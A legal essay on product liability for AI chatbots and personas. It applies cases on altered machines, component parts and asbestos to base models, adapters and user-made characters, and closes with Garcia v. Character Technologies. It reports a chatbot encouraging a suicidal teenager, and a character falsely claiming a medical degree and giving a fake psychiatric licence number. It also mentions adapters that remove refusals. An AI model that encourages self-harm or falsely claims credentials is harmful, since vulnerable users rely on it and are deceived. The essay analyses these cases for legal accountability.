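Justice Handler's opinion in *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984) sent the case back for trial. It treated a change as substantial only if it materially alters the product's design or function and also affects the danger of using it. A jury could find that the employer's trip wire did both. But the machine was made without an interlocked gate, and if that defect contributed to the injury, the manufacturer remained liable however much the employer had changed the machine.

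So far this is compatible with the New York cases, where *Robinson* protects a manufacturer only if the product was safe when sold. But Handler went further and held that a manufacturer can also be liable for the danger created by the change itself, if the change was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented it or reduced its effects.

The second case tested that principle on a product that was safe when sold. Fred Brown was standing near a gas heater in a salvage yard's garage when the heater flared up and set his clothes on fire. About 15 years earlier, his employer had removed its safety shut-off valve and related parts, and it was running at roughly 100 times the gas pressure it was built for. Brown's expert said such abuse was common knowledge in the gas industry. He proposed connecting the valve with a left-handed thread, which would have made it harder to remove and cost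 a few pennies more. The manufacturer's witness had searched files going back to the 1950s and found no report of a similar alteration.

In *Brown v. United States Stove Co* (1984), Handler declined to follow *Robinson* and applied a test of "objective foreseeability", meaning what a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated from general experience in the industry when it made the product. The company's empty files were therefore no defence, because they showed only what it had known. But Brown could not have met the test by showing a remote or theoretical possibility.

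Brown still lost. His evidence was only that a left-handed thread would have made the alteration "more difficult". He did not show that it would probably have stopped an employer that went on to overload the heater for years. The court concluded that any design flaw was too remote from the fire to be a legal cause.

New York and New Jersey therefore differ more in their reasoning than in their results, although some cases would come out differently. Gerald Robinson's case would probably have reached a jury in New Jersey, because the manufacturer had seen gates with holes in them and Robinson's expert had proposed hand controls that would have kept working after the customer cut the hole. A developer that publishes its model's weights would find it harder in New Jersey to argue that it could ignore adapters that strip out refusals. But under *Brown*, the plaintiff would have to identify a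 design that would probably have withstood the user's training, and one that only slowed the user down would not be enough.

Legislatures have written foreseeability into statutes too. Ohio's product liability statute, as a federal court quoted it in a 2003 case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Class 10*, measures a design's risks in light of "reasonably foreseeable uses, modifications, or alterations". The statute can also make a supplier liable as if it were the manufacturer if the supplier's own alteration made the product defective. If courts treat a chatbot as a product, that provision could apply to a platform that puts its own personas on a developer's model. Louisiana's statute covers uses that a manufacturer should reasonably expect of ordinary people in similar circumstances.

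### Defect, causation and fault

Section 2 of the third Restatement ties design defects to the product's "foreseeable risks of harm", and the Restatement does not separately require that the product reach the user unchanged. Steenson (1998) reproduces the section from the final draft in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*. Comment p to that section deals with misuse, modification and alteration together. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains that, under this approach, misuse bears on whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how much the victim's own fault should reduce the damages.

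*Role of Misuse in Products Liability Litigation* (Fischer, 1979) gives two examples that help to separate defect from proximate cause. In the first, a motorist tows a car with battery booster cables and they snap. The cables are not defective, because copper conducts electricity well and it is reasonable to sell booster cables that are unsuitable for towing. In the second, a soda bottle has a flaw that could make it explode. Someone empties it safely, then uses it to pry apart two heavy objects, and it breaks. The bottle was defective, but a court might well find no proximate cause, because the risk that made it defective was explosion.

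Fischer also imagines an eccentric who commutes in a concrete truck and crashes when a hidden flaw makes the brakes fail. No manufacturer would expect this use, but the driver should recover damages because bad brakes are dangerous on any journey. Conversely, a manufacturer could foresee someone wearing track shoes to the cinema, but owes nothing when they slip on a wet floor.

The same rule should apply to a user's odd configuration. Suppose the man's medic also spoke in rhyme, which no developer had expected. If the underlying model would have approved the dose in plain prose, the rhyming is as irrelevant as the concrete truck. His instruction not to mention doctors is different because it may have contributed to the bad answer. The jury would have to decide whether a reasonable design would have kept its precautions despite that instruction. If so, the man might still lose part of his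 damages for giving it.

### Seven warnings on a saw

Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi miter saw in February 1995 for repairs around his house. The next day he tried to cut a piece of wood about four inches high, but the blade guards stopped the blade from passing all the way through. He undid four screws, took the guards off, finished the cut and kept working without them. About twenty minutes later the blade flew off the saw, partially amputating his left thumb and cutting his right leg.

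The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards, and Hood admitted that he had read the manual and most of the labels. He argued that he thought the guards were meant to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade. Nobody had told him that the blade could come off, although another customer had sued Ryobi over a similar accident in the 1980s.

In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.* (1999), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Hood's warning and design claims. Chief Judge Wilkinson held that the warnings did not have to describe every consequence of ignoring them, because labels that try to cover every accident become too long to read. The design claim failed because Maryland law does not require manufacturers to predict that customers will violate clear and simple safety warnings.

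This is hard to believe as a statement about human behaviour. Hood had pointed out that safety inspectors often cite employers for running equipment without guards, and In Compliance Magazine calls it obvious that some users will ignore warnings. The decision makes more sense as a rule about who should bear the loss when a person reads a plain instruction and deliberately does the opposite. Wilkinson drew that distinction himself, accepting that everyone has lapses of attention and that a manufacturer cannot excuse a missing guard by telling people to keep their fingers away from the blade.

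*Hood* and *Moran* both applied Maryland law. Ryobi gave seven warnings and was not liable for a fairly predictable accident, but Faberge, whose bottle had no warning, was liable for a bizarre one.

A warning must be adequate to give the maker this protection. In *McConnell v. Cosco*, the Ohio case that quoted the state's statute, a babysitter left an eleven-month-old boy unattended and unstrapped in a high chair. He slid down, and the tray caught his neck and cut off the blood supply to his brain. The chair had labels on its back and under the tray with instructions to strap children in and stay with them. Following those instructions would have prevented the injury, but the judge still let a jury consider whether the warnings were inadequate, because they did not include the risk of strangulation and were placed where the babysitter had no reason to look.

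A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes looks more like the high chair's labels than the saw's. It does not tell the man that instructing the model not to mention doctors may also turn off its caution about pills. A warning about that risk, shown as he typed the instruction, would make his position more like Hood's. But a company's list of prohibited uses can also be used against it. In Compliance Magazine notes that a plaintiff may treat a warning against some conduct as an admission that the manufacturer foresaw it. OpenAI would have to address that argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, where it has pleaded misuse.

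### The trouble with hindsight

After an accident, a jury can easily persuade itself that anyone would have seen it coming. Justice Schreiber agreed with the result in *Brown* but objected in a separate opinion that "almost any human action is foreseeable", and that calling the test objective did little to limit it. He warned that juries might now have to decide whether manufacturers should expect people to use knives as toothpicks. He would have asked instead whether it was fair to make every buyer of a heater pay for a redesign because of what one employer had done. The company had sold 50,000 of the heaters over twenty years without a recorded complaint about removed safety devices.

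Courts have partly met this objection by demanding evidence. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Guarino v. Mohawk Containers Co., Inc* (1983), the plaintiff lost without a trial because he offered no facts suggesting that his use of the product was foreseeable. A 2015 appeal decision published by New York Courts concerned a man who fell ill after salvaging scrap metal, including asbestos-lined valves, from vacant buildings. Even assuming the valves were badly designed, the judges ruled for their manufacturer because it could not reasonably have foreseen that use. Another decision from New York Courts concerned a child who threw a broken piece of a dry-erase board at, or near, a sibling. Children had not spent years watching a cartoon hero do this, and the manufacturer did not have to anticipate it.

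Under a model jury instruction from New Jersey Courts, the misuse or alteration must have been reasonably foreseeable when the product left the defendant's control.

Foreseeability seldom settles a case by itself, and this is the better answer to Schreiber. Fischer discusses a court that said a car manufacturer need not design for crashes off cliffs because they are unforeseeable. He replied that they are foreseeable, which is why road builders put up guardrails. The manufacturer is not liable because nobody can build a car that survives the fall. He thought courts often used the word "foreseeable" to announce a conclusion they had reached on other grounds. A second instruction from New Jersey Courts, for design claims, avoids this problem by requiring jurors to assume that the manufacturer knew the accident could happen as it did, and then decide whether it was still reasonably careful to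 sell that design.

Verdicts are still hard to predict. *In Compliance Magazine*, drawing on a treatise by David Owen, reports that courts have reached conflicting decisions in cases where young people rocked a vending machine until it fell on them, and in cases where children played with petrol cans that had no child-proof cap.

A heater leaves the factory once, but a hosted model stays on the developer's servers and keeps answering new questions. A plaintiff could therefore argue that what the developer should have expected must be judged as of the date of the conversation, by which time the developer may have seen the same misuse thousands of times. Even a manufacturer of ordinary goods can face a separate claim for failing to act on misuse it discovers after the sale. If the platform had already received complaints about the medic's advice on pills, it could not dismiss the next injury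 as foreseeable only in hindsight.

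## Parts added by someone else: the asbestos and component cases

In *Robinson*, one company made the whole machine and its customer then damaged it. A persona often has several makers. A developer trains the model, an author writes or trains the character, and a platform puts them together. Courts have dealt with two kinds of lawsuit over assembled products. Injured people sue either the maker of a part, because the finished product was dangerous, or the maker of the finished product, because somebody later fitted a dangerous part to it.

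### The maker of a part

McArthur Davis, 25, had worked for about three months at a Sharp factory in Memphis that made microwave ovens. His line had six Komatsu presses, each with a "light curtain", an infrared beam across the front that stopped the line when anything broke it. Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put a robotic unloader in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that press's curtain switched off. In September 1996, Davis reached between the posts of the disabled curtain to remove a scrap of metal. A colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb.

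He settled with Orii and continued against Komatsu, although his own expert criticized the press line and not the press as a separate machine. A federal appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court what state law required of component makers. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the judges adopted section 5 of the third Restatement. Under section 5, a company that sells components is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

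- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The company substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Restatement's commentary explains that a broader rule would force component makers to become expert enough to check designs for which their customers are already responsible. Its examples of substantial participation include designing a part specifically for the finished product, helping to change the product so that it accepts the part, and playing a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough. Neither is technical help or advice by itself, so Komatsu would not become liable merely because its technician had installed the presses. The Tennessee judges left Davis's own claim to the federal court.

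### A base model as a component

In a persona product, the base model is the component, and the developer is in Komatsu's position. The reasoning behind section 5 suits a general-purpose model quite well. Suppliers of chains, valves and sand cannot become experts in everything their customers might build, according to a California decision quoted in a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025). Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe a similar separation in AI, where people can fine-tune a model (train it further) without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer need not know that they are doing so or why.

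A developer that publishes a guide to writing character descriptions is probably only giving technical advice, but one whose engineers adapt a model to a companion app's characters looks more like a participant in the design. According to Mondaq's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker based on allegations of this kind of involvement.

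In California, however, the component rule protects a supplier only when the manufacturing process transforms the component into a different end product. A written character description does not change the model's weights. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the platform is selling the developer's model with some added text, and that the model caused the injury while doing what its developer built it to do. An adapter or a merge changes the model's calculations, so it makes a better case for transformation. The developer's claim to be only a component maker may therefore be stronger when the user has changed the model more substantially.

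It is also harder to decide whether a model is defective "in itself". An engineer can test a press on its own, whereas a model's answers always depend on the text it receives, and an empty character box is only one possible setting. Suppose the base model refuses to approve a double dose of heart medicine when it has no persona, but approves it when playing the army medic. The developer would compare its model to Komatsu's press, which was safe until somebody else's layout disabled the curtain. The man's lawyer would reply that the developer supplied the model to play characters, so it has to keep its precautions while playing them. The lawyer has the better argument if the developer promotes role-play, since whether a design is defective depends on its foreseeable uses. Nothing in the Tennessee opinion suggests that Komatsu promoted its presses for use without their curtains.

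### Gaskets on an aircraft carrier

Asbestos lawsuits reverse the positions. The defendant's product works safely, and the danger comes from a part that another company made.

Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier USS *Oriskany* from 1965 to 1967, supervising the men who repaired equipment in its engine and boiler rooms. To reach a pump or valve, they tore off asbestos insulation. They also replaced the asbestos gaskets and packing that sealed the equipment, and this work filled the air with dust. Nearly 40 years later he developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos, and died at 62. His family sued Crane, which had made valves for the ship, and Warren, which had made pumps.

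Crane and Warren supplied their equipment by 1943, with asbestos seals inside because the Navy required them. But the Navy replaced those seals long before O'Neil came aboard, and other companies made the replacements and the insulation. An intermediate court still allowed the claim, reasoning that a manufacturer is responsible for dangerous products "with which its product will necessarily be used".

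In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that a manufacturer is not liable, in strict liability or negligence, for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of products. Neither exception applied. The family had no evidence that the pumps and valves needed asbestos to function, and Crane made some valves without it.

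Justice Corrigan's opinion gives practical reasons for the rule. A pump maker generally has no continuing relationship with gasket makers, so it cannot press them to improve their products, and it earns nothing from their sales. Under a broader rule, it would have to study every product that customers might foreseeably use with its pumps. Users would receive so many warnings that the warnings would lose their value. The court did not decide what should happen if a product cannot operate without a defective part.

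O'Neil's family had relied on *Tellez-Cordova*, an earlier California case about a man who developed lung disease while grinding metal with power tools. The dust came from the metal and from abrasive discs attached to the tools, not from the tools themselves. He alleged that the tools were useless without the discs, and that the discs were harmless until a tool spun them. Corrigan accepted that the toolmakers had a duty to warn, because the intended use of their tools inevitably produced the dust and the action of the tools released it. She did not want to extend the duty to every dangerous combination of products, because makers of matches would then have to warn about dynamite.

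### The three rules in *DeVries*

Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered similar facts and imposed a duty to warn in some cases. Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries had served on Navy ships and developed cancer. Five companies had supplied equipment such as pumps, blowers and turbines, much of it without asbestos ("bare metal"), and the Navy had added the asbestos on board. The asbestos suppliers were bankrupt and the families apparently believed that the Navy was immune, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to give a warning that might have led the men to wear masks.

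Courts had developed three rules for such cases.

| Rule | When an equipment maker must warn about a part that someone else adds |
|---|---|
| Foreseeability | It could foresee the combination, even if its product did not need the part |
| Bare-metal defence | Never, if it did not make, sell, distribute or install the part |
| Middle rule | Its product requires the part, and it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous |

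The court below had chosen foreseeability. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), six justices chose the middle rule. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that foreseeability would make manufacturers imagine and warn about countless combinations, while the bare-metal defence would excuse a maker that knew its product needed something dangerous. A manufacturer has a duty to warn when three conditions are met:

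1. Its product requires the incorporation of a part.
2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the finished combination will probably be dangerous when people use it as intended.
3. It has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

The majority treated a part as required if the manufacturer directs users to add it, if the product would be useless without it, or if the manufacturer originally fits a part that it knows will need replacing with a similar one. Kavanaugh thought the equipment maker was often better placed to warn than the parts maker, because it knows what the finished product will be. A gasket maker may know only that its gaskets could go into many machines. The decision sent the families' claims back for the trial court to reconsider under the new test, without awarding them any money.

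Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have kept the bare-metal defence. He argued that whoever makes a dangerous product can usually prevent harm from it most cheaply, and has less reason to do so if others share the cost of failing to warn. He added that a cook who buys a butcher's knife expects warnings about knives, not undercooked meat. He also thought the test was hard to apply, because it was unclear whether asbestos hung on the outside of a boiler was "incorporated", or whether a part was "required" if a less effective substitute existed. If the whole ship was the integrated product, a propeller maker might have to warn about insulation around the turbine.

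Gorsuch accepted that a manufacturer whose original product contained asbestos might remain liable after a replacement part merely perpetuated the same danger. This distinction could matter for AI when the base model already gives bad advice about pills and an adapter changes only its voice, because the adapter has then perpetuated the developer's defect.

### How far other courts have followed

*DeVries* is a decision about maritime law, which has traditionally given sailors special protection, and the majority declined to set a rule for other injuries. New York and Maryland had already adopted similar rules. The New Jersey Supreme Court followed in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc.* (2020), which applied strict liability. A plaintiff there must show that the original product contained asbestos parts, that it needed them to function, that routine maintenance required similar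 replacements, and that exposure to the original or replacement parts was a substantial factor in the disease. Two dissenting justices objected that manufacturers would now pay for illnesses caused by products they had neither made nor sold.

Tennessee reached the opposite result in *Coffman v. Armstrong International*. Donald Coffman repaired equipment at a chemical plant from 1968 to 1997 and developed mesothelioma. Justice Roger Page's majority opinion rejected his claim based on the state's product liability statute (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). The dissent cited evidence that the manufacturers knew, or should have known, that their equipment needed asbestos parts to be usable (Tennessee Supreme Court, 2021). Venkateswaran (2023) agrees with the dissent's result and argues that adding a warning label is a small burden compared with a fatal cancer.

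*Impact of DeVries Decision Regarding Bare Metal Defense in Asbestos Litigation* (Kinsley, 2022) reports that most courts outside maritime law had declined to follow *DeVries* by February 2022. Courts in Georgia and Delaware had refused to apply it, while federal judges in Louisiana and Wyoming had used it as guidance on state law.

### Why an adapter differs from a gasket

A finished model is like the pump, and an adapter is like a gasket that someone else fits. *O'Neil* would usually protect a developer that released a sound model. *DeVries* usually would too, because a model trained for conversation works without an adapter. A closer case is a raw model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Many people would find it useless without further training, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the developer had reason to expect the trained version to be dangerous.

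But a pump works the same way whichever gasket the Navy fits, and the gasket gives off dust when cut, whether or not it is in a pump. An adapter, by contrast, does nothing by itself. The software adds the adapter's numbers to the model's weights, and every word of the reply depends on both. Training the medic to sound gruff may therefore also change how he answers questions about pills. Experiments on fine-tuned models have found such side effects. A court could not easily conclude, as the court in *O'Neil* did, that the harm came entirely from another maker's product.

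The grinding tool and its disc make a better comparison, because the adapter is harmless until the model runs it. The comparison is still imperfect, because the tools in *Tellez-Cordova* inevitably produced harmful dust, whereas a model works without adapters and most adapters are probably harmless. The plaintiff could rely on *O'Neil*'s exception for a product that contributes substantially to the harm. The developer would cite the match and the dynamite, where the match also contributes to the explosion. The developer's argument is stronger when an author trains an adapter specifically to remove refusals than when the author wanted only a new voice and the refusals disappeared as a side effect.

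*Rastelli v. Goodyear*, a 1992 New York case discussed in *O'Neil*, bears on merged personas. The judges did not require Goodyear to warn about another company's dangerous wheel rims just because Goodyear's tyres fitted them. But they said that case was different from one in which two sound products become dangerous together and each maker may have a duty to warn. The cautious medic and the reckless daredevil might be such a pair, although each author would say that nobody could have expected the other character.

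A developer cannot escape every duty to warn by calling the adapter someone else's product. If ordinary training easily erases a model's refusals, that is a weakness in the model itself, and even Gorsuch accepted that manufacturers must warn about the risks of their own products. The developer could tell adapter authors to test again for dangerous answers after training. The man talking to the medic probably would not read this advice, though the adapter's author might.

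*O'Neil*'s practical reasons also apply less well to a hosted service. Crane could not control which gaskets the Navy bought twenty years later, but a developer that hosts adapters keeps control over them and may earn money whenever people use them. A developer that publishes its weights for download is closer to Crane's position.

### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Some recent proposals divide responsibility by who controls or changes each part of an AI system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats a system built on another company's model as a stack of layers, and would hold whoever controls the failed layer liable. This would work if a platform's separate content filter broke down, but it works less well for an adapter, because the model and the adapter produce the answer together and there may be no single failed layer.

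*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes shifting some liability from the developer to the deployer or user when someone downstream removes the safeguards from a model accessed through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. But such a model usually stays on a server that its developer or another host controls. A developer that runs the server may be able to detect and stop the change, so the case for reducing its liability is weaker than when a user has downloaded the weights.

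The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would largely abandon the component analogy for the most capable models. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else's "substantial alteration" was the proximate cause of the harm. The alteration must have changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. This excludes routine fine-tuning, prompt configuration, and any modification that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable. A developer that publishes its weights would therefore remain responsible as manufacturer for many adapters, including some that remove refusals. Under *Robinson*, the same developer would have a defence to a design claim if those refusals had worked properly before the change.

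## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a chatbot platform built on user-made characters

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a mother sued a chatbot platform over her son's death, and also sued Google for allegedly supplying part of the technology. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered how product liability applies to the platform, whose users write many of its characters, and let nearly all of the mother's claims continue. The defendants had asked for dismissal before either side presented evidence, so Conway had to assume that the mother's allegations, which remain unproven, were true.

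### What Sewell Setzer used, and who made it

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023. The app was then rated for ages 12 and up. He talked to chatbots playing a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to ones playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He quit his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without Daenerys. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and thought social media was the cause.

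In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys chatbot that he would come home to her. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the chatbot urged him to. He took his own life moments later.

Users create a character by entering a name, a description and a longer definition, and can share it or keep it private. They can also write a role for themselves, which affects how characters treat them. Sewell had at least two, Jaeden and Daenero, and the characters called him by those names. Character.AI calls this role a "persona", but that word usually means the character the AI plays, so "user role" is clearer.

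| Layer | In Sewell's case | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| App design | No age check, no way to exclude indecent content, dots that make a character appear to be typing | Character Technologies |
| Character text | The name, description and definition of Daenerys | The company or a user; Conway did not say which |
| User role | Jaeden and Daenero | Sewell |
| Model output | Each reply | The company's model, working from the character text, the user role and the conversation |

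Garcia alleged that user-made characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, whatever their authors write. That allegation helps her case against the company but would have hurt a case against a character's author. She did not sue any authors. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent Alphabet, which she later agreed to drop.

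The company could have argued at trial that Sewell shaped the conversations himself, but he had only filled in a box that the app provided. That made him more like the forklift driver in *Lopez*, whose machine was built to run without its guard, than like the factory that cut a hole in a safety gate. Courts also generally judge whether a 14-year-old was careless by comparing him with other children of the same age.

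### Defects in the app and ideas within it

Strict liability applies only to products, and the company argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida follows section 402A of the second Restatement, which lists examples of products, such as cars and water heaters, but doesn't define the term. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. Conway cited a case in which a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. The claim failed because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content.

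She also cited *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was about the app itself, not any idea it conveyed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the missing age check, the lack of reporting tools, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. She reasoned that conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

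An age check is easy to classify as part of the app's design, but the mannerisms are harder. The typing dots are part of the interface, but Garcia also complained about "Uhm" and "Heh", which are words in the replies. Conway did not explain how much of the way a chatbot talks counts as design. If "Uhm" counts because the company built the model to talk that way, a habit of agreeing with whatever the user says might count too.

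Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the distinction "completely nonsensical" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that designing an app is itself a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. That last argument became weaker in June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

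His second argument proves less than he thinks, because discussing a lathe's defects also requires discussing what the lathe does. A court could make the line easier to apply by asking whether the plaintiff can describe the safer design without listing ideas that characters may not express. An age check would pass this test. A feature that interrupts the role-play and offers help when a child mentions suicide would probably pass too, although it has to react to words. A rule that Daenerys may not be jealous would fail because it restricts what a character may express.

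The man who doubled his heart medicine on the army medic's advice would have a harder case than Garcia, because his complaint is about one wrong answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a strict liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed to produce. The platform would liken its chatbot to the encyclopedia, while the man's lawyer would liken it to the charts. The lawyer would have a stronger argument in attacking the design that let a persona switch off the model's caution.

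Garcia's side read the ruling more broadly than its words allow. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by her co-counsel, the core issue was whether the language model is a defective product. Conway's holding on products concerned the app, though she also treated the model's humanlike manner as an alleged defect when discussing Google.

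Some critics oppose any strict liability for AI. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that it would discourage systems whose benefits are large but less visible than the harm. That is a fair worry when liability is imposed without weighing benefits, but in a design-defect case under the risk-utility test, the jury does weigh them.

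### Duty and warnings

Garcia also claimed negligence, which required her to show that the company owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was equivalent to custody, but Conway found no legal authority for this.

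Conway accepted a more general argument. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it if they can control it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers of humanlike chatbots before the launch, and Conway held that they could control the risk they had created. This reasoning suits a hosted platform, which can quickly change how every character behaves, but it would be harder to apply to a developer whose model weights others have already downloaded.

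The failure-to-warn claim survived too. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or used parental controls. In Florida, a plaintiff who did not read the label loses a warning claim, but Conway knew of no rule requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of obeying labels. Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger was enough. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning inside it. That is a good reason to put the warning where parents will find it, such as in the app store.

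### Google as an alleged component maker

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model on a non-exclusive basis in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

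Conway applied the same component rule that Tennessee's highest court had adopted in the Komatsu case. She wrote that Google would not have supplied a component merely because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged, among other things, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Conway cited the cloud service as evidence that Google had substantially participated in building its technology into the app. Garcia said the product would not have existed without the service's specialized chips.

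The cloud service is the weakest part of this reasoning. A power company does not help design a product just because the product needs electricity. Conway herself contrasted Google with a manufacturer that had worked with Saturn to design car seats, yet had not substantially participated in designing the car. Her better point is that Google tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs, which she noted in a separate part of the ruling, on whether Google had aided and abetted the company.

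Goldman reads the decision as suggesting that any developer might be strictly liable when another company builds on its model. He fears that developers would then stop letting others build on their models. The component rule is narrower, because a developer is not liable under it for supplying a non-defective model unless it substantially participates in what the other company builds. But he has a point about the alleged defect, because nearly every chatbot sounds human, and the rule would protect very few developers if that alone made a model defective.

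The aiding claim required Google to have actual knowledge that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. As evidence, Garcia cited a warning from Google's own researchers that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. Conway allowed the inference that Google knew. Goldman notes that Google or the startup might have dealt with the problem after 2021, and Google had not yet had a chance to show this. The inference also gives developers a reason not to study such dangers, because a developer that never did would leave less evidence of knowing about them.

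Google rejected the whole theory, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A spokesperson called Google and Character.AI "entirely separate" and denied that Google had made or run the app or supplied any part of it.

### Whether a character's reply is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, relying on users' right to receive the characters' words. Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights, and that a model's output was not speech because no expressive intent was behind it.

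Conway agreed with the company on the first point, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. Neither side convinced her on the second. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have received constitutional protection, but she wanted to know how they were alike. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and in her view the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" did the same.

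Conway turned to a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about content moderation. Barrett had imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. She doubted that a human would then have made an expressive choice. Conway thought the characters' output resembled the tool's decisions, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

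*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organization Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), describes the judge's analysis as cursory. According to FIRE, the company had argued that the First Amendment barred this suit just as it had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. Goldman is blunter, writing that stringing words together is what speech means and that the real question is who the speaker was. He thinks the company weakened its case by relying on listeners' rights and saying little about its own right to publish. He is also uncomfortable defending a listener's right to receive words when the listener was a child allegedly addicted to them.

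Goldman is probably right that the replies are speech, but Barrett's question seems better suited to deciding whose speech they are. A person who writes a jealous queen or a gruff medic has plainly made an expressive choice, so a user-made character has a stronger claim to protection than a chatbot without a persona. However, neither the character's creator nor the company chose the wording of the last message Sewell read.

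Treating the chatbot's replies as speech would not have ended the case. American law holds people liable for some kinds of speech, including false advertising and a doctor's careless advice, and a requirement to check ages does not punish any message. The company's speech argument would have been strongest against claims based on what the Daenerys chatbot said, and Conway had already excluded those claims from strict liability.

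### Emilie's licence number and Section 230

Companies that host other people's words usually rely first on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, but Conway's ruling does not mention it. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create, because the statute counts anyone responsible for creating or developing information, even "in part", as a provider of that information.

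A case from Pennsylvania shows how poorly this fits a user-made character. A state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, Emilie said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. Users had had about 45,500 interactions with the character by mid-April 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

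According to the law firm Dechert, a user created Emilie. That user gave the character its profession and cast the visitor as a patient. The model apparently generated the licence number, unless the user had put it in a part of the character's definition that visitors do not see.

The platform would compare the description to a forum post. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a housing site could lose its protection for questions it required users to answer about their sex and family status, but kept it for an open comments box. A character description is much like that comments box, except that the platform's model then uses the author's few words to produce thousands of new sentences. The sentence with the false number may be one that no user ever typed.

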